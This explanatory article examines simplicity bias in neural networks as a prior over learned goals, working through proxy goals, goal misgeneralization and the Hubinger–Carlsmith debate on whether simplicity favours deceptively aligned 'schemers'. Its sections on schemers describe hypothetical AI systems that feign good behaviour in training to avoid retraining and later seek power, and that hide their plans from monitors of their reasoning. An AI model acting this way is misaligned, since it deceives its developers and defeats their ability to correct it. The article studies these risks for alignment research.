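# Simplicity bias in neural networks as a prior over learned goals

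## Parameters, functions, policies and goals

Simplicity bias is the tendency of artificial neural networks to compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. It appears even before training, when a network's adjustable numbers have random values. Machine-learning theorists care about the bias because it may explain why very large networks predict well on data they were not trained on. It also interests researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intended. Several goals can fit a system's training equally well, and the bias seems to offer a way to predict which of them the system will have.

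The prediction starts from facts about a network's parameters and ends with a claim about its goals. Functions and policies lie in between, and it is easy to move from a claim about one level to a claim about the next without noticing.

### From parameters to functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters' values determine the network's output for every possible input, and the table of these inputs and outputs is the function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, defined the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting θ of the parameters to the function f_θ the network computes with those values.

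Their small test case is a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 units, and a single output, also 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs allow 2⁷ = 128 different input patterns, so a function here is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸. The network has roughly 2,000 parameters, each of which can take any real value, so many parameter settings must produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Changing one weight slightly usually flips none of the 128 outputs. Each function the network can express occupies some region of parameter space, and these regions need not be the same size.

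The prior over functions, P(f), measures that size. It is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute the function f. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) write it as an integral over parameter space, where each point counts as 1 if the network computes f there and 0 otherwise, weighted by the chance of drawing that point. P(f) is roughly the share of parameter space that computes f, though that share depends on how one draws the parameters (usually from a bell curve of a chosen width). For a network as small as the one above, one can estimate the larger values of P(f) by drawing parameters many millions of times and counting how often each function turns up.

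### What the prior does once there are data

Training uses a set of examples, S, each an input paired with its correct output. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time, and large networks routinely end up with no errors on S. Many different functions can still fit S perfectly. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) matched every training example and differed only on the other 64 patterns.

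To see what the prior contributes, replace SGD with a much cruder procedure. Draw parameters at random, throw the draw away if the network gets any training example wrong, and repeat until a draw survives. The chance that the survivor computes f follows from Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

The term P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every example right and 0 if it gets any wrong. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the data, so it is the same for every f. The posterior probability of f is therefore proportional to P(f) if f fits the data, and 0 otherwise.

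Suppose function A has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), B has 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion), and C has 2⁻¹⁵. C has the largest prior, but it gets one training example wrong, so it is ruled out. A and B both fit the data perfectly, so A is 2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻³⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as B. If no other function fit the data, the procedure would return A about 99.9% of the time, even though both functions had very low priors.

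The comparison holds only between two individual functions. Suppose that 1,024 functions, each with B's prior of 2⁻³⁰, all fit the data. Together they have the same total prior probability as A, so the odds of ending up with A are even. Because complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, the prior must steeply favor each simple function over each complicated one to have much effect.

### Simple by what measure

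Simplicity is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string made of "01" repeated a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A string of two million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The definition also covers functions, since a function with a one-bit output for each of 128 inputs can be written as a string of 128 bits.

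Changing the reference machine, say from LISP to Python, shifts the complexity of any string by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines. This constant can still be large compared with the difference in complexity between two goals.

Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. Bédard shows that more than three quarters of the strings of any length cannot be compressed by more than two bits. The physicist Ard Louis, in an account of his group's work for the University of Oxford, applies the same counting to learning. He argues that most functions that fit a training set are also complicated, so a learner without a strong bias against them would nearly always pick one that predicts badly. P(f) therefore has to fall steeply with complexity. If the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, P(f) has to fall by about half per bit just to keep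 the total probability at each level of complexity from growing.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeded a billion bits. That program would be a short description of a string that, by assumption, has no short description. Experimenters therefore use computable substitutes. The most common in this literature is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which scores a string by how well it can be compressed by reusing its earlier pieces.

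### Policies, rewards and goals

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. When a neural network runs the agent, the policy is the function the network computes, which maps inputs such as camera images or text to outputs such as movements or words.

The reward signal is part of the training set-up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) treats the reward as a function that assigns a number to each combination of a state of the world, an action, and the state that follows. The training algorithm uses those numbers to adjust the agent's parameters. If the parameters stay fixed after training, the developers can delete the reward function without changing how the agent acts.

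A goal is what the agent's internal computation aims at, if it aims at anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a test: a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Some researchers say "objective" or "mesa-objective" instead. The second term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. On this account, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm running inside it and can't be settled by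 its outward behaviour alone. Ngo and colleagues thought it far from obvious that existing agents passed their test, and called it an open question for agents that consist of a single network with no separate planning component.

Suppose a firm trains a watering robot in a greenhouse. The robot gains a point for watering a plant in dry soil and loses one for watering a plant in wet soil. In this greenhouse, every plant in dry soil has drooping leaves, and no other plant does. A robot with the goal of watering dry plants and a robot with the goal of watering drooping plants would take the same actions and earn the same points, however long the firm trained them there. If the firm then moved both robots to a greenhouse full of upright cacti in dry soil, only the robot with the goal of watering dry plants would water them.

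Watering drooping plants is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned as much reward in training as the intended one. Langosco and colleagues produced real cases in video games. One agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, and it later ran to the far right whether or not the coin was there. An agent that fails this way keeps its skills but applies them to something else, like the robot that drives neatly past the cacti. If the robot had tipped over, it would have lost a skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of failure by also scoring agents with the proxy as the reward, on levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior. An agent that scores badly by the intended reward but well by the proxy has evidently kept its competence.

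More varied training would fix the greenhouse case, since a few cacti would expose the difference, but it does not always help so directly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a world where the only way to light a lamp is to press a button, which always turns the lamp on ten seconds later. The reward depends only on the light. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp lit both press the button as often as they can. Someone analysing the data could tell from the delay before the reward that the light is what counts, but training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same for both.

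A schemer behaves as intended in training only as a means to a different, longer-term goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for a model that understands its training process and performs well in it specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose a third robot's goal is to control as many greenhouses as possible next year, and it has worked out that the firm retrains robots that water badly. It will water the dry plants faultlessly to avoid being retrained. Unlike the robot that likes drooping plants, whose goal happens to line up with the reward, the schemer earns its points on purpose, and its goal need have nothing to do with plants.

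### The inference from simple functions to simple goals

Training has left the greenhouse robot's goal undetermined, and the prior over functions seems able to resolve it. That inference takes four steps, each of which can fail independently.

1. *Networks favour simple functions.* Randomly drawn parameters give simple functions much more probability than complicated ones. Any evidence for this concerns particular network designs, particular ways of drawing the parameters and particular measures of complexity, so the preference could weaken, or turn into a preference for something else, when one of these changes.

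2. *Training keeps that preference.* SGD does not draw parameters at random and discard the failures. It walks downhill from a starting point, and it may reach some regions more easily than their size would suggest. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume, informally, that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error close to uniformly. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) attaches a similar condition: the prior is informative about trained networks as long as SGD approximates Bayesian inference well enough. Training can also depart from the Bayesian picture in the direction of more simplicity. That picture rules out any function with a single error, but real training often stops short of a perfect fit. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a network's biases may then lead it to a simplistic solution even where the data,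 fitted perfectly, would single out the intended behaviour.

3. *Policies are such functions.* A network that runs an agent does compute a function, so in one sense this is true by definition. What may not carry over is the rest of the picture. A classifier learns from a fixed list of inputs with correct answers. A reinforcement learner has no list of correct actions, its own choices determine what it observes next, and training pushes it towards high reward instead of zero error. "Fits the training data" then has no sharp meaning, and the tidy rule that P(S | f) is either 1 or 0 goes with it.

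4. *Therefore simple goals are favoured.* Langosco and colleagues make this move when they cite the work on the parameter-function map in support of their expectation that learned proxies will tend to use simpler features than the intended objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a version for schemers, in which a general simplicity bias favours deception because it lets a simpler long-term goal take the place of the one the developers trained for. Yet P(f) attaches to whole functions. A policy's complexity includes everything the agent knows about its surroundings and every skill it has, and the goal may account for very little of the total. A simple policy may also contain no goal at all. And if two agents with different goals would act identically on every possible input, they compute one and the same function, and P(f) gives no reason to expect one goal over the other.

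## The view that simplicity favours simple, unintended goals

A trained network must encode any goal it has in its parameters. The goal its developers intended usually needs a long description, while some unintended goals that would have earned the same reward need only a short one. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour those unintended goals. The earliest version of this argument was about proxy goals that training had failed to rule out. A later version predicts schemers even after training has ruled out every goal it can.

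### Short proxies

Hubinger and colleagues made the early case for this view in 2019. They expected almost every training method to have a bias towards simplicity, partly because developers often penalise complicated parameters and partly because networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. They thought this bias would favour systems that search for good actions, since a search procedure can be shorter than the list of rules it replaces. They then asked what goal such a system would have.

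Only one goal is the intended one, perhaps with a few equivalent phrasings. Very many other goals, called proxies, can coincide with it in training, so there are more chances for one of them to have a short description. Suppose, for illustration, that description lengths are spread evenly at random between 0 and 100 bits. The intended goal would average 50 bits, while the shortest of nine proxies would average 10. Hubinger and colleagues expected that in most cases several proxies would be simpler than any faithful version of the intended goal.

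They illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection rewarded early humans for spreading their genes, but nothing those humans could see, hear or touch revealed that genes existed. "Spread your genes" is short in English, but a human who cared directly about genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that affect its spread, so the goal would have been very long. Goals about food and pain can be short because both are much closer to the senses. The length of a goal therefore depends on what a system's inputs already supply.

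More varied training could rule out simpler, unintended goals, but Hubinger and colleagues expected this to get exponentially harder as the intended goal became more complex. If the intended goal takes n bits to write down, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 shorter descriptions, which is 1,023 for a ten-bit goal and more than a billion for a thirty-bit one. Most of these describe goals that would never have earned much reward, and one well-chosen training situation can eliminate many at once. Hubinger and colleagues still thought the task would be very difficult, though not impossible, for a very complicated goal, and they described their work as speculative.

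### Three models with the same behaviour

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk by Evan Hubinger, supposes that developers have varied the training data enough to remove every proxy goal that shows up in behaviour. In the video game, for example, they have moved the coin around until the agent no longer runs to the right for its own sake. A model that still performs well must understand exactly what its developers are training it to do. If simplicity favours an unintended goal even then, more varied training data will not help.

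Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all reach this point and behave perfectly in training. He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible.

An internally aligned model's goal is the training objective itself, which its parameters specify in full. It is like Jesus, who follows the Bible because he has the same values as God.

A corrigibly aligned model instead has a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what the developers want. Hubinger compares this model to Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out what that is. Hubinger also compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. The duckling needs no inborn description of its mother, and this shortcut works well unless the first thing it sees is a human.

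A deceptively aligned model is a schemer, and its long-term goal can be anything. Hubinger's example is Blaise Pascal, who would rather study mathematics but obeys the Bible to stay out of Hell.

Suppose the greenhouse firm now wants its robot to care for every plant as the head gardener would. An internally aligned robot would store all of her preferences in its parameters, including which weeds she likes to spare. A corrigibly aligned robot would store something like "do what the head gardener wants" and learn which weeds to spare by watching her. The schemer would store "control as many greenhouses as possible next year" and spare the right weeds as a means to that goal.

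### The cost of each goal

To compare the complexity of these models, Hubinger divides each into a world model, an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. All three robots have to understand the greenhouse, and all three have to plan, so he treats the first two parts as the same in each. The total length is

L(model) = L(world model) + L(optimiser) + L(goal)

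and when one total is subtracted from another, only the difference between the goals is left.

An audience member objected that the schemer must be more complicated, since it has its own goal and also has to model the training process. Hubinger replied that the relevant length is that of the algorithm stored in the parameters. The schemer works out the training objective from its world model each time it runs instead of storing it as a goal, so the result exists only in temporary values that the network computes. This extra reasoning makes the schemer slower, which would count against it if training favoured fast algorithms, but Hubinger expects developers to move away from such a bias because it makes models generalise worse.

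An internally aligned model has to encode the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned model has to encode the simplest pointer that picks out the right thing in every training situation. A schemer has to encode the simplest possible long-term goal, whether that concerns paperclips, stamps or gold coins. If the developers train for something more complicated, both kinds of aligned model have to encode more, but the schemer does not.

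The following invented bit counts compare the length of the goal when the training objective is simple ("water plants in dry soil") and when it is complicated ("give each plant the care the head gardener would choose").

| Kind of model | Simple objective | Complicated objective |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | 42 bits | 400 bits |
| Corrigibly aligned | 45 bits | 60 bits |
| Deceptively aligned | 40 bits | 40 bits |

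Suppose each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, so that a model of length L has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A model k bits shorter than another is then 2ᵏ times as likely. With the simple objective, the schemer is 2² = 4 times as likely as the internally aligned model and 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the corrigibly aligned one. If these are the only candidates, their probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%. With the complicated objective, the schemer is 20 bits shorter than its nearest rival, which makes it 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times as likely. The odds against the internally aligned model are a 109-digit number to one.

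The corrigibly aligned model matters most here because it is the schemer's closest competitor when the objective is complicated. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that schemers and corrigibly aligned models might both be shorter than internally aligned ones, since both can learn the details of the objective from their surroundings. The 2022 talk adds a reason to think that the schemer is also shorter than the corrigibly aligned model. The corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer to exactly the right thing, and many similar pointers would be wrong. The robot could end up with a pointer to whatever the head gardener says, to whatever the person in her chair says, or to whatever is written in the firm's computer. When these differ in training, a robot with the wrong pointer loses reward, so training has to make the pointer more precise, which takes more bits. A schemer that discovers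 it has misunderstood the gardener only has to correct its beliefs.

Hubinger thinks the reward signal is usually quite complicated to describe in terms of the agent's surroundings, though one might expect it to be easy to point to. It is ambiguous too, since "the reward" could mean the output of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors. Developers could also train the model on cases where the stored reward value and their instructions disagree.

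### How large the gap is

Hubinger describes alignment as some number of "bits underwater", where each bit is a factor of two that developers have to make up by changing how they train. He doesn't estimate how many bits the gap is. Ten bits would mean odds of 1,024 to 1 against the aligned model, and he thinks something as modest as training an ensemble of models might overcome that. If the gap were ten thousand bits, the odds against would be a 3,011-digit number to 1, and developers might have to redesign training completely.

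Hubinger also applies the scale to particular safety measures. One proposal is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and train against any sign of scheming. He guesses that this would be worth about two bits. It would rule out schemers that reveal their plans in the text, but the next simplest schemer, which leaves them out, is barely more complicated. When a commenter asked about doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception, he answered that this came to only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction. Carlsmith later estimated the size of the effect and thought it was probably small.

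### Counting and simplicity

Hubinger first compares how many goals fall in each class. By his count, there is essentially one way to have exactly God's values, several ways to point at the Bible, and an enormous number of things a Pascal might care about. He then compares the shortest goal in each class. He calls this a slightly more concrete version of the same argument, but the two comparisons can give different answers.

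The counting argument assumes that individual models are roughly equally likely. If there are a million possible schemers for every aligned model and each model is equally likely, the odds are a million to one in favour of a schemer, regardless of how long the models' goals are. The simplicity argument gives models very unequal probabilities and would work even if there were only one possible schemer, provided its goal was short. Adding more schemers may change the result very little. A million extra schemers whose goals are each 30 bits longer than the simplest one's would together have about 0.1% of the simplest one's probability, because 2²⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰.

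To get the probability of a whole class, one adds up its members. If N(n) is the number of goals of length n in the class, then

P(class) ∝ Σ N(n) × 2⁻ⁿ

The simplest member's probability is a reasonable approximation of the class's if this sum is not much larger than its first term, which depends on how fast N(n) grows. Suppose there is one goal at the shortest length and the number of goals grows by half with each extra bit. The class is then four times as probable as its simplest member, so using the simplest member alone gives an error of two bits. That hardly matters if the gap between classes is 20 bits. But if the number of goals doubles with each extra bit, every length contributes as much as the shortest one, and the simplest member's probability is a poor estimate of the total.

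When several goals tie for the shortest description, their probabilities add up. Paperclips, stamps and gold coins seem about equally easy to specify, so Hubinger's shortcut of judging a class of goals by its simplest member may understate the probability of schemers. He says only that this is a good approximation under a simplicity prior.

Both arguments need facts about real networks, because a list of conceivable goals doesn't show how much of parameter space each goal occupies. For example, there may be only one set of values identical to God's, but a great many parameter settings could implement it.

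### What has to be true

The calculation applies only if training reliably finds the simplest model that fits, whatever happens along the way. Hubinger calls this low path dependence. Under high path dependence, two runs of the same training process can produce very different models, because chance events early in training determine which later changes are easy. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both were live possibilities, with a range of cases in between.

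Hubinger cites mixed evidence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently. Evidence for the other side comes from grokking, in which a small network gives poor answers to arithmetic problems for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. An audience member pointed out that grokking disappeared in that experiment without weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters, so it may be more a result of the penalty than of how networks learn. Hubinger also expects schemers under high path dependence, but there he argues that turning an existing proxy into a long-term goal is a small change that greatly improves performance. That argument doesn't depend on the length of the finished model.

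The assumption that the model fully understands the training objective also limits what the argument can predict. A model that doesn't know it is in training can't behave well in order to survive it, so the talk gives no reason to expect schemers among systems that know little about their own situation.

The most disputable assumption is that a model has a separate slot for its goal. Robert Kirk challenged this in a comment on the forum version of Hubinger's talk. Kirk argued that for the schemer to do well in training, its world model must already contain a full account of the training objective and a reference its planner can use to pursue it. An aligned model could use the same reference as its goal. This would take about as long to describe as the schemer's own goal, which is presumably also a reference to some concept in the world model. If the aligned model's world model lacks this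 account, then the schemer's world model is longer, and the first part of Hubinger's sum no longer cancels.

Kirk's point is strong because it follows from Hubinger's own assumption that every model understands the objective. Hubinger's remarks about pointers partially answer it, since the aligned model has to fix one pointer to the objective in its parameters, while the schemer can revise its choice as it learns more. The remaining difference in complexity is the information needed to choose the right pointer in advance, which could be much less than the information needed to describe the objective. Kirk also doubted that a long-term goal is as simple as the talk suggests, since the world model and the planner would both have to extend far enough into the future to use it.

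Hubinger called the talk a simplified story. When asked where humans would fit, he said that they are a mixture of the three kinds and that machine-learning systems will probably be a mess as well.

### The exception for next-token prediction

If a schemer wins because the training objective is complicated, it should lose most of its advantage when the objective is simple. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and four co-authors, 2023) argues that this is the case for pre-training, the first stage of training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training score depends on how much probability the model gave to the actual next token.

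The co-authors measure a goal by its "description complexity given a good world model". Predicting text well requires knowing a great deal about people, places and computer code, but that knowledge belongs to the world model, which a schemer would need too. The remaining goal, to give high probability to the right token, is almost trivial to write down. They conclude that it is about as short as the simplest long-term goals, so an internally aligned predictor incurs little or no penalty. They contrast this with the goal "satisfy human preferences", which stays complicated even for a model that knows everything about the world, because the goal must still specify which facts about people count as their preferences.

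A predictor also has to represent how the world gives rise to the text it sees, which the co-authors call its camera. The camera might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The simplest predictor would consider every possible source of its data, including a simulation run by someone else, which the co-authors regard as dangerous in its own right. Restricting a predictor to physical sources takes extra bits, and a schemer could save them by working out at run time whatever account of the data served it best. But a schemer also needs a camera to track progress towards its own goal. One that wants paperclips, for example, must have some way to count them. Which model is simpler then depends on which camera is shorter, so the co-authors suggest that developers keep the predictor's camera short by collecting data as simply as possible.

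Hubinger's rough probabilities from 2022 already reflected some of this. Writing as evhub, he put the chance that deceptively aligned models would appear at about 80% if reinforcement learning in complex environments was the first route to transformative AI, and at about 30% if GPT-style language modelling was. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

The exception may not survive later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the answers that people rate highly. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the result might still be a predictor, one that now predicts what a particular helpful assistant would write. But the model's parameters then have to contain the description of that assistant, which a written prompt would otherwise have supplied. If the description is long, a schemer with a short goal could again be the simpler model.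 The paper suggests mixing more pre-training into this stage, or penalising the model for drifting too far from its pre-trained state. It argues that the model is likely to remain a predictor mainly if path dependence is high, because the starting point of training matters much less otherwise. The simplicity argument applies when path dependence is low, and in that case starting from a predictor offers little protection.

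## The view that goals cost too few bits for simplicity to matter

One can accept most of Hubinger's analysis and still think it predicts very little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that a schemer can probably have a simpler goal than an aligned model, other things being equal, but he doubts the difference is big enough to matter. Any capable model has to learn the complicated concepts anyway, so a schemer saves only the bits needed to turn one of them into a goal, and he suspects that this takes very few.

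### What a simpler goal saves

Hubinger measures a model's complexity by the length of a program that carries out the same algorithm. Carlsmith mostly counts the parameters the network itself uses to encode the algorithm, which avoids having to choose a programming language. Counting parameters also leads to the explanation he finds most convincing for why training would favour simplicity. A goal that takes up fewer parameters leaves more for other work that earns reward, such as predicting what will happen next.

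Carlsmith's list of alternatives to the schemer includes one that Hubinger's three-way comparison left out, a model that wants high reward in the current episode (a single run of a training task) and has no plans beyond it. The schemer has a clear advantage over its rivals only if their goals are complicated, and Carlsmith points out that developers might train for something as simple as getting gold coins on the episode. He also doesn't see why accurate next-token prediction, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats as a very simple goal, would be much simpler than reward.

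Hubinger also assumes in his calculation that scheming takes no extra parameters. Carlsmith thinks that reasoning about when to play along and when to defect might need extra parameters, particularly if real networks don't divide neatly into a world model, an optimiser and a goal. But he accepts the division for the sake of argument and asks how much a schemer could save by having a simpler goal.

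### A million parameters for honesty

Carlsmith's first estimate starts from GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters. The model seems to represent many complex concepts, plausibly including honesty, helpfulness and reward. He assumes that it has at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, and that together they use at most 1% of its parameters, or ten billion. On these assumptions, honesty takes at most about a million parameters.

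Suppose the simplest goal that would lead a model to scheme takes a single parameter. The schemer then saves 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network, by leaving honesty out of its goal.

Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative and notes that an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. If the same ten billion parameters covered that many concepts, each would get an average of 20,000. A million parameters is only the average for the original 10,000 concepts, so honesty could take more. The 1% is also a guess, but even if the 10,000 concepts took up the whole network, each would average only a ten-thousandth of it.

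### From concepts to pointers

The schemer can't save those parameters, because it also needs its developers' concept of honesty in order to pass for an honest model.

The relevant measure is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the goal once the world model is in place, as in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Carlsmith thinks this number is very plausibly small, since training may be able to reuse the parameters that already represent a concept when it turns that concept into a goal.

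He illustrates this with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent than pleasure does. But once a model has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that aiming at wabi-sabi takes more parameters than aiming at pleasure. (Achieving it might be harder, but that's a separate matter.) If the goal is a pointer that amounts to "go for that", a more complicated "that" needn't make the pointer longer.

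If the network stored its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simplest first, more complex concepts would need longer pointers. Carlsmith, who credits the image to Daniel Kokotajlo, imagines pleasure, which takes 23 parameters to represent, at location 15, and wabi-sabi, which takes 10,000, at location 125,355. In binary, the first location has 4 digits and the second has 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer, even though the concept itself takes 9,977 more parameters to represent.

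Even this smaller difference depends on how the network assigns addresses to concepts. It might give the shortest addresses to the concepts it uses most, whether or not they are simple. A greenhouse robot, for example, would then have a very short address for what the head gardener wants.

Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument is strongest if it counts only the bits needed to point to concepts, not the bits needed to store them. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634 and reward is at 35,364. If at least one goal that would motivate scheming lies between locations 1 and 100, the schemer has the shorter pointer. Many goals would motivate scheming, so training could produce a schemer using any of many addresses, whereas an aligned model needs one particular address or a close equivalent.

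### Hubinger's reply about stored concepts

Hubinger doesn't accept that pointers to complicated goals take few bits to specify. In *Sticky goals* (2022), which proposes experiments on how training changes an agent's goals, he repeats that a pointer gets harder to create as the training objective gets more complex, and he expects training to eventually favor schemers for that reason.

A commenter raised much the same objection that Robert Kirk had made to the 2022 talk, and Hubinger again answered that the schemer can work out the training objective each time it runs. Kirk then suggested that an aligned model could use the same procedure, with a fixed goal of pursuing whatever the procedure produced.

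Kirk later wrote that a conversation with Hubinger had changed his mind. If simplicity is the only influence on training, the world model may be very short, perhaps just a model of physics, and the network may work out everything else when it runs. In that case, its parameters contain no concept of honesty for a goal to refer to, so an aligned model's parameters would have to specify its whole goal.

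Carlsmith imagines a network that already stores a dictionary's worth of concepts in its parameters, while Hubinger imagines one that may store little more than physical laws. Language models seem much closer to Carlsmith's picture, because a model that does a fixed amount of computation for each token could hardly work out what humans are from physics every time someone asked it about honesty. Hubinger's reply would be stronger for a system with far more computing time, which might need fewer stored concepts.

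### Fifty bits for a pointer

Carlsmith's second estimate is an upper bound on the number of extra parameters needed to point to a non-scheming goal. He supposes that the world model contains 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could become goals. Since there are 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 bits, a network could give each concept its own 50-bit label, so an efficient labelling would average at most 50 bits. He then assumes that the simplest goal that earns full reward without scheming has a pointer of roughly average length, and that each bit takes one parameter. That goal would need at most 50 more parameters than the schemer's, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. He expects the details to be tricky and offers the estimate only as an aid to intuition.

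A 50-bit difference is close to a worst case for the aligned model, because it assumes that the schemer's pointer takes zero bits. If every concept had a 50-bit pointer, there would be no difference. The difference is large only if the network gives very short pointers to a few concepts, including a goal that motivates scheming.

The number of concepts is also generous, at more than a thousand for every parameter in the network. With 500,000 concepts, 19-bit labels would be enough. Carlsmith says the exact number doesn't matter much, which is true for the share of the network's capacity, since 19 and 50 parameters are both negligible, but not for the odds.

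### What each bit is worth

The earlier calculation assumed that a model's prior probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits. Under that assumption, a schemer that is 50 bits simpler than the aligned model has 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) times its prior probability. The table applies this rule to Carlsmith's examples, assuming one parameter per bit.

| Comparison | Difference | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds for the simpler goal |
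|---|---|---|---|
| Location 100 and location 12,634 | 7 bits | 7 in a trillion | 128 to 1 |
| Location 15 and location 125,355 | 13 bits | 13 in a trillion | 8,192 to 1 |
| A free pointer and a 50-bit pointer | 50 bits | 50 in a trillion | 1.1 quadrillion to 1 |
| One parameter and a full copy of "honesty" | 999,999 bits | 1 in a million | a 301,030-digit number to 1 |

Carlsmith and Hubinger could therefore agree on the number of bits and still disagree about schemers. Fifty bits is well above the 10 Hubinger thought manageable and far below the 10,000 that worried him.

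Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how steeply probability falls with complexity. If the odds favoring the simpler goal are 2 raised to the power β × ΔK, where ΔK is the difference in complexity in bits, then Hubinger's calculation corresponds to β = 1. With β at 0.1, a 50-bit difference gives odds of only 32 to 1. With β at 0.01, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, and simplicity hardly matters. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

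The right value of β depends on why training favours simple models. If the only reason is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses, what matters is the share of capacity it frees. Fifty spare parameters in a trillion would barely improve performance, so training would hardly favour the schemer.

If the bias comes from the prior over functions, the size of the network doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose a pointer works only when 50 particular parameters each have the right sign. A random draw gets each sign right half the time, so it gets all 50 right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. However many other parameters there are, they serve the same function in both models, so they don't change the ratio of the models' probabilities. A real network could build the same pointer in many places, which would raise the probability of both models. Carlsmith's estimates therefore show that the saving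 in capacity is trivial, but they don't show that it has little effect on a model's prior probability.

### The hydrogen prediction

A steep prior would also affect which goals schemers have. Carlsmith considers someone who believes that training selects very strongly for simple goals, that this favours schemers, and that the path training takes doesn't matter. This person should apparently expect a schemer's long-term goal to be extremely simple, perhaps the simplest there is, even if it had nothing to do with training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal.

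Few people expect schemers to have the simplest possible goals. In the usual stories, a schemer's goal, such as getting gold things for all time, grows out of its training. But a prior steep enough to favour schemers over aligned models has to be just as steep between one schemer and another. If hydrogen took 3 bits to point to and long-term gold took 13, then with β at 1 the hydrogen schemer would be 1,024 times as likely.

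Someone could answer that gold is simpler for this particular model because training has made it important. Carlsmith allows for that possibility but notes that the intended goal and reward are especially prominent in training, so they should also become easier to point to. A schemer's goal might still be simpler, but by a smaller margin.

Nobody has refuted the hydrogen prediction by finding a schemer with some other goal, and Carlsmith admits that his scepticism may come from doubting that the training path can be ignored. His argument is mainly that, to be consistent, anyone who relies on a very steep prior to predict schemers has to accept its predictions about their goals, or explain why the path matters for the goal but not for the scheming.

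### No true goal to predict

Carlsmith also questions why simplicity should apply to goals. A common explanation for the success of neural networks is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses predicts them better. If the greenhouse robot has to predict when soil will dry out, it has a fact to get right, and a preference for simple explanations helps. But there is no corresponding fact about which goal the robot should have, unless some form of moral realism is true.

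He compares a network that favours simple goals anyway to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simpler morality, out of a habit that works well in science. A network could have such a habit, but the fact that simplicity helps with prediction gives little reason to expect a preference for it in goals. A network could in principle have a strong simplicity bias in its world model and a weak one in its goal.

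This argument is weaker against a bias that is present before training. If randomly drawn parameters tend to produce simple functions, they do so whether or not simplicity is useful, and the same tendency might extend to whatever part of the network encodes a goal.

### An easy target after pre-training

Critics of the case for schemers also argue that current training methods make the intended goal easy to specify. A language model learns about following instructions and ethics during pre-training, before developers train it to act as an assistant. Developers can then tell it in words what they want, and later training only has to connect the model's behaviour to concepts it already has.

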